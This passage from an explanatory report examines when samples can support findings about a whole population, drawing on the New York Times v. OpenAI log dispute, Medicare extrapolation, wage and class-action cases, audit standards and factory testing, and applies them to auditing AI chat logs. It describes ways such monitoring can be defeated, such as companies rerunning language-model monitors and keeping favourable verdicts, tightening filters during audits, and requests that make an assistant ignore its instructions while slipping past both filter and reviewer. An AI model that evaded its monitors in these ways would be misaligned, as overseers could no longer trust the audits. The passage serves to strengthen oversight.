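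The conversations that OpenAI replaced would have to be very unusual to change, on their own, the finding that copying was rare. Suppose that OpenAI replaced two million conversations. To double the count from 24 to 48, the original two million would have had to contain about 26 instances, a rate 11 times as high as in the rest. That is possible if most of them used news sites, but they would have to differ greatly from the rest of the sample. Deletions before the plaintiffs chose their list could matter more, because they may involve far more conversations and because the result of the only known comparison is secret.

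The plaintiffs still want to use the sample, though not as representative data. They would use individual conversations to show how OpenAI's products work and what they do with news articles. Rejecting the sample as representative doesn't rule this out, because a biased sample can still contain a breach.

The plaintiffs also want the court to find that the full logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, and to tell the jury so. Such a finding would be a penalty for destroying or withholding evidence rather than an estimate of how often ChatGPT copies articles. If the plaintiffs are right about the sample's flaws, the sample can't provide that estimate either.

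### What the New York judges have found

Judge Wang found that objections by OpenAI's lawyers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning of the company's main technical witness, and she ordered him to testify again. At a hearing in January 2026, she called the first, heavily redacted version of the sample unusable. These rulings concern how OpenAI handled discovery and don't establish how often ChatGPT repeats articles.

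The plaintiffs' motion claims that OpenAI violated the preservation order, intended to deprive them of evidence, and biased the sample with its replacements. These are still allegations. In February 2026 Judge Wang described how and whether OpenAI had complied with the order as "an ongoing issue". The 24 matches come from OpenAI's own expert, and no judge has adopted them as fact.

The motion to exclude the sample was still pending in September, when PPC Land reported that the plaintiffs were waiting for the court to decide it before seeking summary judgment against OpenAI on ChatGPT's outputs. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion since. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the parties were also still waiting for a decision on summary judgment.

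## When do courts and payment agencies extrapolate from a sample to a total?

US judges have ordered AI companies to hand over samples of chatbot logs, but they don't appear to have extrapolated from one yet. For decades, courts and government agencies have extrapolated from samples to totals for medical bills, working hours and research grants. The most detailed rules come from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people.

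### When Medicare may extrapolate

Medicare pays most bills first and checks some of them afterwards. The private contractors that process its bills received more than 330 million claims in fiscal year 1985. In *Use of Statistical Sampling to Project Overpayments to Medicare Providers and Suppliers* (1986), the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which then ran Medicare, allowed contractors to project an overpayment from a sample if the claims were numerous, showed a pattern of wrong billing or unnecessary treatment, and couldn't feasibly be reviewed one by one. HCFA gave the example of a case where calculating each overpayment separately would cost a substantial part of the money the contractor could expect to recover.

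Since 2003, Congress has allowed a contractor to extrapolate only if the Secretary of Health and Human Services determines that there is "a sustained or high level of payment error", or that documented efforts to educate the provider have failed to correct the error. *Gentiva Healthcare Corporation v. Sebelius* quotes this condition from section 1395ddd(f)(3) of title 42 of the US Code. The same provision bars providers from appealing a finding that the level of error is sustained or high.

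This condition protects providers who make occasional mistakes from a repayment demand covering thousands of unchecked bills. It has little statistical purpose, because a random sample can estimate a low error rate as validly as a high one.

HCFA's successor, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), gives contractors instructions in chapter 8 of its *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2024). According to RACmonitor's *CMS Revises and Details Extrapolation Rules*, contractors "shall" use sampling when they find a sustained or high level of error, and "may" use it after education has failed. They choose a provider and a period, define the universe (the population), the sampling unit and the sampling frame, and draw the sample. It must be a probability sample from the frame, according to CMS instructions quoted in Eli's Hospice Insider's *Industry Note*. Contractors then check each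 sampled unit for underpayments as well as overpayments, because counting only overpayments would inflate the total.

What counts as a high level of error is less clear. The manual lists several signs, such as an error rate of at least 50% in an earlier review, a provider's billing history, or information from a criminal investigation. A lawyer for providers overstates the rule in RACmonitor's *New Extrapolation Restriction Already a Boon for Providers Facing Audit Scrutiny* by claiming that contractors can no longer extrapolate from an error rate under 50%.

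### Why Medicare demands less than its best estimate

The best estimate of an overpayment can easily be too high, because the sample may happen to contain unusually bad claims. Medicare allows for this by demanding a smaller sum. Fallon Health Weinberg, a health plan that follows CMS's policy on the point, demands the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval, which exceeds the true overpayment in only about one sample in ten. For a simple random sample it is approximately:

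Sum demanded = N × (average overpayment − 1.28 × s/√n)

N is the number of claims in the population, n is the number reviewed and s is the standard deviation of the overpayments in the sample. Suppose a clinic submitted 100,000 claims, and the overpayments in the sample have an average of $40 and a standard deviation of $90.

| Claims reviewed | Best estimate | Sum demanded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4 million | $2.85 million |
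| 400 | $4 million | $3.42 million |
| 1,600 | $4 million | $3.71 million |

A small sample makes the estimate less certain, but the agency then recovers less money, which is a good answer to the complaint that the sample is too small.

A regulator that fined the online pharmacy for every conversation that stated a dose could do the same. If 30 of 3,000 sampled conversations stated a dose, the regulator would count the lower bound of about 77,000 breaches for the month instead of the best estimate of 100,000. To show that its rate was below a limit, the pharmacy would have to use the upper bound, about 123,000 at the same level of confidence. In both cases, the side that relies on the sample uses the bound less favorable to it.

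The lower bound doesn't protect a provider against mistakes by claim reviewers. If reviewers wrongly reject valid claims, the average overpayment rises, and so does every figure in the table.

### What a provider can do about the demand

Three home-care companies challenged the whole method before the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in *Chaves County Home Health Service, Inc. v. Sullivan*. Chief Judge Mikva (1991) describes how the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) audited claims that Medicare had already approved and paid.

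| Company | Claims under review | Sample | Claims represented by each sampled one | First demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaves County | Over 1,000 | 200 | At least 5 | About $47,000 |
| Albuquerque | Over 2,000 | 200 | At least 10 | About $138,000 |
| Bayonne | Over 10,000 | 320 | At least 31 | Over $1.5 million |

The companies won appeals on many of the rejected claims in the samples, which reduced the sums. For Bayonne, reversing the decision on one sampled claim would remove the projected overpayment on about 30 others.

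The companies mainly argued that the law required a separate decision on each claim. They said extrapolation had taken away their right to appeal, because nobody could tell them which claims outside the sample Medicare had rejected or why. Mikva replied that Medicare had produced "a monetized estimate of the scope of a provider's overcharges", which the companies could appeal, and had not rejected any particular claim outside the sample.

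The court assessed due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, by weighing the companies' interest in keeping the money against the risk of error and the burden on the government. It considered the risk fairly low if the sample was representative and statistically significant. It also relied on the provider's options for answering the demand. The provider could contest the decisions on sampled claims, attack the statistics, or draw its own random sample to show a lower rate of rejected claims. It could also prove that so many of the unsampled claims were valid that the projection had to be wrong.

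The court admitted that this last course would be "a daunting burden" when there were thousands of claims, but thought that reviewing them all would burden the agency just as much. HCFA had taken the same view, and presumed that an amount estimated from a sample was right unless the provider proved otherwise.

Some of the court's reasoning is weaker than its result. It approved of the idea that minor errors tend to balance out, which is true of random sampling errors over many audits but not of errors from a reviewer who is always too strict. The companies had also failed to challenge the statistics at the earlier stages, so the court never had to decide whether the samples were valid. And it upheld HHS's reading of the law partly out of deference to the agency, under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The end of that doctrine matters less than it might, because the 2003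 condition on extrapolation implies that contractors may extrapolate.

In *Illinois Physicians Union v. Miller*, an earlier case about Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, the trial judge upheld Illinois's sampling but found that the state had violated due process. It had not adequately told doctors how it would audit them or that they could rebut the result. The judge ordered the state to publish rules, and gave one doctor 120 days to present evidence against a demand for $18,508 or pay it.

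Providers still bring such challenges, without much success. In November 2026, another federal appeals court rejected a medical device supplier's claim that the auditors' methodology had violated its right to due process (Ferrarin, 2026, *11th Circ. Backs $2.5M Medicare Audit Repayment Demand*).

### The dispute over Medicare Advantage

Extrapolation is much less settled in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private insurers a fixed monthly amount for each member, with higher amounts for members with costly diagnoses. Auditors check whether medical records support the diagnoses of a sample of members, and CMS traditionally recovered only the overpayments found for those members. A 2023 rule let CMS apply the sample's error rate to everyone covered by the contract. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* (2025)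 gives the example of a $1 billion contract for which CMS would demand $50 million if 5% of the sampled diagnoses were unsupported.

The insurers' main objection was that CMS checked their diagnosis codes against medical records but set its payments using codes from ordinary Medicare, which nobody had checked. Suppose 100 people in ordinary Medicare have a diabetes code, but only 90 have diabetes, and each of those 90 costs an extra $1,000 to treat. The average extra cost per code is $900, so CMS pays $900 per code. An insurer whose members have the same mix receives $90,000 for 100 codes, which covers its extra costs. If an audit then removes the 10 unsupported codes, the insurer keeps $81,000 and is $9,000 short. A company could face a similar problem if a regulator set a limit on breaches using a lenient monitor and then enforced it with a strict one.

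CMS accepted the argument in 2012 and promised an offset, called the fee-for-service adjuster, but dropped it in the 2023 rule. In *Humana Inc. v. Becerra* (2025), the Northern District of Texas vacated the rule because CMS had changed its justification without giving the public a fair chance to comment. CMS had first relied partly on a study suggesting that coding errors didn't cause systematic underpayment. When commenters asked to see the study, CMS said it had misplaced it. CMS then redid the study, but abandoned it after further criticism and relied on new legal arguments. The court did not decide whether the offset was necessary or whether extrapolation was valid.

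The government appealed in November 2025. *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA* (Brewer, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 5 October 2026 the appeal judges seemed doubtful that CMS had followed the proper steps. CMS has meanwhile proposed a new rule. According to Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026), the proposal, released on 16 November, would allow extrapolation for payment years from 2018, again without the offset. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

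Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026) explains that, for payment year 2020, CMS samples only members whom its models rank in the riskiest quarter for overpayment, taking 35 to 200 from each contract. This is a sensible way to find overpayments, but the sample's error rate would probably be too high for the contract's other members. CMS could validly extrapolate that rate to the riskiest quarter. When it issued its guidance in March 2026, it had not decided whether to extrapolate at all. The new proposal would let it sample and extrapolate within such groups.

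### Can a sample prove fraud?

To recover an overpayment, Medicare needs to show only that it paid too much. Under the False Claims Act, the government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, must also prove that the defendant knew its claims were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The government can then recover three times its loss and a penalty for each false claim.

In *United States ex rel. Martin v. Life Care Centers of America* (2014), the government alleged that a nursing-home chain pressed its therapists to provide the most expensive level of therapy regardless of what patients needed. Its expert reviewed a random sample of 400 of the 54,396 patient admissions. Life Care asked a federal court in Tennessee to rule that the sample could not prove liability for the other admissions. Judge Harry Mattice refused because he found nothing in the False Claims Act that prohibited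 sampling, and thought that requiring proof of every claim would let the largest frauds escape liability. Life Care could still attack the sample at trial, where the jury would decide how much weight to give it. The company settled for $145 million in 2016, before any jury considered the sample.

A South Carolina judge reached the opposite result in 2015, in a whistleblower case against Agape, a group of nursing homes. Judge Joseph Anderson held that whether a patient needed a service depended on that patient's medical chart. The charts still existed, so the whistleblowers didn't need a sample to replace lost evidence. They replied that experts would need four to nine hours for each of more than 10,000 patients, at $400 an hour, for a total of $16.2 million to $36.5 million. The government's own estimate of its loss, also based on a sample, was about $25 million.

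In its 2017 Agape decision, the Fourth Circuit appeals court held that the Attorney General could veto a settlement between the whistleblowers and the company. It dismissed the appeal about sampling without deciding the issue, because whether a sample is suitable depends on the facts of the case, and the court had agreed to consider only pure questions of law at that stage. Some lawyers still read the appeal as a ruling on sampling.

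The facts of the two cases don't easily explain the different rulings, since the Life Care claims also depended on what individual patients needed. The best distinction is that the government alleged a company-wide policy at Life Care. But Judge Mattice put more weight on the cost of reviewing every claim, while Judge Anderson was willing to impose that cost on the whistleblowers. Judge Mattice's position on cost is more persuasive, because if reviewing the records costs about as much as the fraud, a company with enough small false claims could keep the money.

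A sample of medical charts proves only part of a fraud case. It can be used to estimate how many claims were unjustified, but it provides little evidence of what the managers knew. The government needs emails, targets or testimony to prove their knowledge. Similarly, a sample of AI logs might show that an assistant stated 100,000 doses without showing that anyone at the company knew.

### Missing time records

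In wage cases, the worker has to prove how many hours went unpaid, but the employer may have no record of them. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), workers at a Michigan pottery claimed pay for the time between clocking in and starting their usual work. The Supreme Court held that workers who prove they did unpaid work can establish its amount by "just and reasonable inference". The employer must then produce the exact hours or show that the inference is unreasonable. If the employer does neither, the court may award an approximate sum.

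The test favours the workers because the law made the employer responsible for keeping accurate records. Without the test, an employer could benefit from failing to keep them. A court could reason the same way about an AI company that failed to keep logs it was legally required to keep, though the court would still need some basis for estimating what the missing logs would have contained.

*Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) extended the approach to a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a group. More than 3,000 workers at a pork plant in Iowa wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson hadn't recorded that time. The workers' expert made 744 video observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 minutes in a third. A second expert added the averages to each worker's recorded hours to work out who had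 earned overtime.

The Supreme Court asked whether each worker could have relied on the same study in an individual lawsuit. The workers did similar work under the same pay policy, so a reasonable jury could have accepted the study's averages for any of them. Tyson argued to the jury that the study was unrepresentative but didn't ask the judge to exclude it as unreliable.

The jury awarded $2.9 million, less than half of the experts' estimate, without explaining how it reached that figure. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out in a separate opinion that this could make it impossible to tell which workers had earned any overtime under the jury's view of the facts. Even if the total was fair to Tyson, some of the money might go to workers who were owed nothing.

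### When managers or jobs differ

The Supreme Court had rejected a different kind of extrapolation in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). About 1.5 million women claimed that Wal-Mart paid and promoted them less than men. To sue as a class, they needed a common question whose answer would help resolve every woman's claim. Wal-Mart left most pay and promotion decisions to local managers, and the majority found no convincing proof of a company-wide policy of discrimination. The women had filed about 120 personal accounts, or one for every 12,500 class members. They also had statistics showing regional pay gaps, but the majority noted that a few stores could account for a regional gap.

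The lower court had approved a plan to try a sample of the women's claims, then use the share that were valid and the average back pay to calculate what Wal-Mart owed the rest of the women. All nine justices rejected this "Trial by Formula". Wal-Mart had a legal right to show that it had denied a particular woman a raise or promotion for a lawful reason, and under the plan it could not have done so for women outside the sample.

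In *Duran v. U.S. Bank* (2014), the California Supreme Court overturned a verdict that had applied such a formula. A class of 260 bank employees claimed overtime. The bank owed none to employees who spent more than half of their work time selling outside its offices, and that share varied from one employee to another. The trial judge heard from 21 employees, including two named plaintiffs who had not been randomly selected. He found that the bank had misclassified all 21 as exempt from overtime, applied that finding to all 260, and refused to hear the bank's evidence about the others, including sworn statements from dozens of them.

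The California court held that a trial plan using statistics must let the defendant present its defences, and that the sample must be random and large enough. The plan in this case met none of these requirements. It estimated average overtime at 11.87 hours a week with a margin of error of 43.3%, so the true average could plausibly have been anywhere from about 6.7 to 17 hours. The finding of liability was also unreliable. Even if the 21 employees had been a perfect random sample, as many as 33 of the 260 could have been exempt from overtime with about a 5% chance that the sample would include none of them.

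### Extending an audit in the European Union

The European Union can extend audit findings from some of an organisation's research projects to others that nobody has audited. The model grant agreement for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, allows this when auditors find "systemic or recurrent" irregularities with a material impact on other grants awarded under similar conditions.

The authority must first tell the organisation which grants it considers affected. The organisation can dispute the list, and it can recalculate the costs of each project itself. If it doesn't recalculate them, or says that doing so isn't practicable, the authority applies a correction rate based on the irregularities in the audited projects. The organisation may propose a different rate or method if it can justify the change.

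Suppose a university divides each researcher's annual salary by 1,500 hours to get an hourly rate, although the researchers worked 1,720. It will overcharge by about 15% on every project that uses this calculation. Auditors can conclude this without a random sample of projects if they know that the other projects used the same calculation. By contrast, if one project leader invented receipts for a conference, auditors would learn nothing from that about what other project leaders did.

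AI logs could support the same kind of inference. If engineers discover that a faulty update switched off the pharmacy's dose filter for all Polish conversations on 12 September, they can conclude that each one lacked the filter. They would still have to read a random sample to estimate how many stated a dose, because most customers probably asked about parcels.

### Money owed and systemic breaches

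The pharmacy's estimate that 100,000 conversations included doses is valid whatever caused them, whether a weak filter, an old package leaflet in the assistant's database or a few persistent customers. The estimate would be enough to set a fine that depended only on the number of breaches.

An overall breach rate wouldn't be enough to show that the breaches are systemic, if "systemic" means that they result from a common policy or defect. One part of an operation can produce most of the overall rate, as with the regional pay gaps in *Dukes*. If an AI provider serves many companies, a single client's badly written instructions might be responsible. An investigator would need to compare breach rates across clients, versions and languages, and then find out what the affected conversations share. A common cause is more plausible when one model serves every client than it was for thousands of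 Wal-Mart managers, but clients can still give that model very different instructions and tools.

Defendants often object that extrapolation keeps them from raising defences specific to individual cases. For example, if the pharmacy's rule allowed the assistant to state a dose to a verified pharmacist, a reviewer who counted every dose as a breach would wrongly include these permitted answers. The pharmacy would also have no chance to defend answers the reviewer had not read.

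The best reply is that the defendant can raise its defences within the sample. If the pharmacy shows that 12 of the 30 doses in its sample went to verified pharmacists, 18 breaches remain and the estimate for the month falls from 100,000 to 60,000. The pharmacy benefits from the other 40,000 or so lawful answers without having to identify them. This works only if it can contest the sampled conversations, which is why Medicare's appeals matter and why the trial in *Duran* was unfair even apart from its statistics.

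The reply is much weaker when the court must decide what the company owes a particular person. A customer harmed by an overdose needs to know whether her own conversation was one of the 60,000. She can't learn that from the estimate, just as Wal-Mart couldn't have learned from the average in *Dukes* which women it owed back pay. She and the pharmacy would have to look at her log, if it still exists.

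## What do auditors and technical regulators count as a representative sample?

Financial auditors, drug and water regulators, and certifiers, like Medicare's contractors, have rules that set requirements for a sample before anyone draws it. Courts usually judge a sample only after someone has objected to it. Several of these rules would improve a finding about AI logs, but some allow failure rates far too high for severe harms, and others depend on conditions that an AI service may not meet.

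### Financial audits

Financial auditors rarely examine every invoice. O'Reilly's *AU-C 530 Audit Sampling* reproduces one US standard's definition, under which a sample is representative if, allowing for sampling risk, it leads to conclusions similar to those the auditor would reach by testing the whole population in the same way. Because nobody can check this directly, the standards mainly cover how auditors plan, draw and evaluate samples.

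The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the US, including *AS 2315* on sampling. Many other countries use International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 530. Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issued one version of it, *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009).

Both standards distinguish sampling risk from non-sampling risk. Sampling risk is the chance that the auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one they would reach by applying the same test to everything. The sample may make the company look worse than it is, which usually means extra work for the auditor. Auditors worry mainly about samples that make the company look better than it is, which can lead to a wrong opinion on the accounts.

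Non-sampling risk is the risk of any error not caused by sampling, such as choosing an unsuitable test or misreading an invoice. It would remain even if the auditor examined every item. This risk can be large for AI logs, because a monitor's false alarms can easily outnumber the real breaches. The PCAOB's view that good planning and supervision can make it negligible is therefore too optimistic for these logs.

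Auditors often use samples to test controls, the checks a company builds into its own work. If a manager must approve every payment, a payment without approval is a deviation. The tolerable rate is the highest rate of deviations at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less if the sample has to provide most of the assurance, and 10% or more if other tests support it.

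The auditor also uses earlier audits or a few trial items to estimate the rate she expects to find. The closer this rate is to the tolerable rate, the larger the sample she needs to tell them apart. If she expects an unacceptably high rate, she normally doesn't test the control.

### Fifty-nine items without an exception

Testing items that either pass or fail is called attribute sampling. Suppose an auditor draws 59 payments at random from a large number and finds that a manager approved all of them. If 5% of all payments lacked approval, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

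0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

This is just under 5%, so she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. With 58 payments the chance would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest sample that supports this conclusion.

A single exception is enough to overturn it.

| Exceptions in 59 | Rate in the sample | 95% upper bound | Chance of so few if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.95% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.8% | 20% |
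| 2 | 3.4% | 10.3% | 43% |

An example in the PCAOB's standard uses a sample of 60 items and a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. It treats no deviations as acceptable and two or more as too many, and leaves the case of exactly one to the auditor's judgement. One deviation in 60 is well below 5%, but the auditor can be only about 80% confident that the true rate is also below 5%. The risk of wrongly accepting the control is therefore about 19%, while the standard gives 5% to 10% as an example of what an auditor might allow.

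An auditor who expects an occasional exception should plan for it by drawing 93 items from the start and accepting the control if at most one fails. If she instead draws 59, finds an exception and then reads another 34 in the hope that they are clean, the control has two chances to pass, and the risk of wrongly accepting a 5% exception rate rises from 5% to about 7.5%. The FRC's text lists a larger sample among the options after a disappointing result, so an auditor who chooses that option needs to allow for the second look in her calculation.

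Auditors who use small samples also reject many good controls. If only 1% of payments lack approval, about 45% of samples of 59 payments will contain at least one exception.

These figures assume a random draw. Both standards also permit haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without using random numbers or a deliberate pattern. That may be reasonable for a room full of paper files, but an AI company has little excuse for not sampling its logs randomly.

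### Errors, missing items and incomplete lists

When auditors test amounts of money, they must project the errors in the sample to the population. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor tests every twentieth item in a list of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 in those 50 items, and projects $60,000 for the whole list. Auditors then compare the projection with the tolerable misstatement, the largest error they could accept in that account. If the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, a projection of $10,000 leaves a comfortable margin, but one close to $50,000 doesn't, because the true error could easily exceed the limit.

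Under ISA 530, an auditor projecting sample errors onto the whole population may leave out an error only if it is an anomaly, meaning it is demonstrably unrepresentative of errors in that population. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, keeps this definition in *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022). The auditor must do further tests to establish with a high degree of certainty that the rest of the population is unaffected. The standard describes these circumstances as "extremely rare", and the error still counts towards the total.

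The online pharmacy could meet this test if the only dose in its sample came from an engineer's test account and a search showed that customers never used such accounts. A customer's strangely worded question wouldn't be enough, because other customers word things strangely too, and engineers often can't trace a language model's reply to a single fault that they could then rule out elsewhere.

An item also counts as a deviation if the auditor can't test it, for example because the company has lost the paperwork. The auditor may replace a selected item only if the test doesn't apply to it, as with a properly cancelled cheque. If 12 of the pharmacy's 3,000 selected conversations had disappeared and the others contained no dose, the team would have to report a deviation rate of 0.4%, not zero.

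Counting every missing record as a failure is a poor way to estimate a rate. In the *New York Times* case, it would mean assuming that ChatGPT had copied an article in every deleted conversation that OpenAI allegedly replaced. But the rule suits a company that wants to prove its own compliance, because the company can't improve its result by losing records.

Auditors must separately obtain evidence that the population they sample from is complete, because sampling recorded debts can't reveal unrecorded ones. The PCAOB's solution is to sample from another source that would include the missing items, such as shipping documents when some sales may never have been recorded. If the pharmacy's billing records list individual conversations, its auditor could draw 59 of them and look for each one in the log. If she finds them all, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of billed conversations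 are missing from the log.

### Why Barr's pooled samples failed

eCFR's *§ 210.3 Definitions*, part of the US rules on drug manufacturing, defines a representative sample as one that consists of units "drawn based on rational criteria such as random sampling" and is intended to portray the material accurately. The definition doesn't set a number of units or require a random draw.

In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (1993), a federal district court in New Jersey had to decide what this kind of rule meant in a factory. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accused Barr, which then made 60 drug products, of poor manufacturing and testing. One dispute was over how Barr tested the powder it mixed before pressing it into tablets. Barr took powder from nine places in a drum, at the top, middle and bottom, then combined the nine portions into one sample and tested that.

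Suppose four of the nine portions had 80% of the intended strength, four had 120% and one had 100%. The mixture would test at 100%, although tablets pressed from most of the drum would be too weak or too strong. Judge Wolin therefore ordered Barr to stop combining the portions when testing whether the powder was evenly mixed. He also thought Barr's 20-gram samples were too large for that test and set the right size at three times a single dose. He allowed combined portions and the larger samples for measuring a batch's average strength, so a sample could be representative for that purpose without being representative for a test of evenness.

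A company would repeat Barr's mistake if it gave every conversation a risk score and reported only the daily average, or if it used a language model to assess a summary of 100 conversations. Either method could hide a few very bad conversations. Each unit the monitor assesses has to be small enough for a single breach to show.

Drug makers objected to the decision on practical grounds. *Blend Uniformity Analysis*, a report that the industry association PDA has since retired, disputed the assumption that firms could reliably take tiny representative samples from a large body of powder. Logs don't have this problem, because copying one conversation doesn't disturb the others.

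The judge also limited how often a firm could retest after a bad result. Barr would retest a failing sample twice and release the batch if both retests and the average of all three results were acceptable. The judge rejected this as an automatic rule, and held that a firm could draw a new sample only if it had evidence that the first was unrepresentative. Firms had to keep unexplained failures in the data. But he also rejected as extreme the government's view that one bad tablet in a million tested would fail a batch.

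Repeated testing is especially tempting when language models are the monitors, because they can give different answers to the same question. If a monitor has a 10% chance of passing a real breach on each run, and its mistakes are independent, a company that ran it five times and kept the most favourable answer would clear 41% of breaches. Having written the procedure down would not be a defence. Pharmaceutical Technology (2021) quotes the judge's remark that many of the practices he condemned were part of Barr's standard operating procedures.

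### A factory that behaved on test days

A factory's waste water, unlike a batch of powder, can change by the hour. US discharge permits, which limit what a factory may release into rivers, therefore require samples to represent an activity over time (40 CFR 122.41(j)). The Environmental Protection Agency's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* explains that the sampling point must be representative of the discharge and the sample must be representative of the period monitored. Permits must also specify the type, intervals and frequency of monitoring that will achieve this, according to the agency's *Monitoring and Reporting Requirements in NPDES Permits* (2021).

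A meat-packing plant manipulated its weekly pollution tests in two ways, according to Waste360's *Permit Violators Serve Hard Time*. The plant doubled its production in 1991 and then greatly exceeded its pollution limits. Its operators released little water early in the week, when they took samples, and much more later. They also ran more tests than the permit required and reported only the results within the limits. An appeals court upheld the convictions of the plant's manager and engineer (ELR, *United States v. Sinskey*, 1997). Their offence was manipulating the tests, so the case illustrates the need for representative samples more than it interprets the rule's wording.

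The plant's reported measurements could all have been accurate, but they were misleading because the plant behaved differently during sampling and someone chose which results to report. An AI company could similarly tighten its filters in the week its auditor visits, or draw several samples and submit the cleanest. If 5% of conversations broke a rule, a single random sample of 59 conversations would have about a 5% chance of containing no violations, but the chance that at least one of five such samples would contain none is 22%.

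An auditor can prevent both by choosing the dates at random after the period has ended and drawing the sample herself. This is much easier with stored logs than with waste water, which nobody can sample once it has reached the river.

### How certifiers choose which sites to visit

Certifiers check whether an organisation has a working management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for an area such as quality or information security. If the organisation has many sites, the certifier may visit only some of them, under rules in the International Accreditation Forum's document MD 1. The accreditation body IAS (2021) summarises the minimum number of visits. An initial audit must cover at least the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. The yearly checks that follow must cover at least 0.6 times the square root, and recertification can cover as little as 0.8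 times if the system has proved effective.

| Sites | Initial audit | Yearly check | Recertification at the reduced rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 30 | 40 |

The certifier also audits the organisation's central function every time, as European Accreditation (2023) confirms in an answer about an organisation with two sites.

These numbers aren't designed to measure a failure rate. If 10 of 100 sites ignored the rules, a random choice of 10 sites would miss all of them about a third of the time. The approach makes sense because IAF (2023) requires the sites to share one management system. The certifier BSI requires a central office that controls the same internal audits, corrective action and management review for every site (*Is my organization eligible for a multi-site certificate?*). A visit to one site therefore partly tests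 the system that runs the others.

ISO 19011, the general guide to auditing management systems, allows both statistical samples and samples that auditors choose by judgement. Its 2018 edition states that a judgement-based sample provides no statistical estimate of the uncertainty in an audit's findings.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, extends this kind of certification to AI by setting requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate can show that the pharmacy has a procedure for reviewing conversations and correcting faults, but not how many conversations stated a dose.

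The square-root rule would be a bad way to choose how many logs to read, because it would give weaker assurance for smaller services, whose customers deserve no less protection. It would require reading 3,163 of the pharmacy's 10 million conversations but only 100 of a smaller service's 10,000. If neither sample contained a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be about 0.1% for the pharmacy and 3% for the smaller service.

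The common-management condition is more useful. If one team controls the instructions, filters and monitoring for the pharmacy's website and app, a fault in the shared system is likely to affect both. A model that serves 400 companies, each with its own instructions and tools, may not meet the condition. TÜV NORD CERT's *Changes to multisite certifications* (2019) explains that, where site sampling isn't appropriate, a new site needs its own audit before the certificate can cover it. An AI developer could likewise test each client's version before claiming that its findings apply to that version.

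### Why 5% is too high for severe harms

A tolerable rate of 5% would allow 500,000 of the pharmacy's 10 million conversations to break the rule. Severe AI failures are usually much rarer than that. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 cybersecurity test runs amount to a rate of about 0.002%. Only about one in 800 random samples of 59 runs would include any of the three incidents.

Auditors can accept deviations from a control in 5% of cases because a deviation often does no damage. For example, a payment that nobody approved may still have been correct. Similarly, an AI system's filter may fail in a conversation where the assistant states no dose. Customers receive a dose only if the assistant states one and the filter misses it. If the assistant states a dose in 0.2% of conversations and the filter fails in 5%, doses reach customers in 0.01% of conversations, provided that the two failures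 are independent.

The PCAOB uses similar arithmetic to decide how much risk a sample may carry. Suppose an auditor wants at most a 5% chance of missing a serious error in the accounts and assumes that such an error would arise if the company had no controls. She puts the chance that the company's controls miss it at 50%, and the chance that her other tests miss it at 30%. Her sample may then miss it with a probability of:

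0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.33

A weak sample can therefore be enough if the other evidence is strong. This is also true of AI logs, but the multiplication is valid only if the checks fail independently. A request worded to make the assistant ignore its instructions may also produce an answer in a form that the filter doesn't recognise, and a language model that reviews the logs may miss it for the same reason.

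The PCAOB also says auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, such as one that could by itself contain an intolerable error. The pharmacy could follow this rule by reading every conversation that mentions opioids or a child's medicine and sampling only the rest. It would have to find those conversations first, and a search for drug names will miss any in which the customer misspelled the name.

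Even a sampling plan that a regulator accepts may not justify an absolute promise. In *United States v. Morton-Norwich Products, Inc.* (1978), a manufacturer argued that it could label products "sterile" once random samples had passed the official test, even though some untested units were contaminated. The US District Court for the Northern District of New York rejected this argument because a label means what its readers take it to mean. A pharmacy that told customers its AI assistant never states a dose would be making the same kind of promise.

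## What do AI laws require of logs, samples and audits?

AI laws use some of financial auditors' vocabulary, such as "reasonable assurance" and "detection risk", but hardly any of their numbers. The European Union's AI Act requires some systems to keep logs, but doesn't require anyone to draw a random sample from them. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, requires yearly audits and sets rules for the samples used in them, but lets the auditor choose the sample size.

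### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This legal category includes AI for ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes that the records must serve: to help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, to help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and to help the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) monitor its operation.

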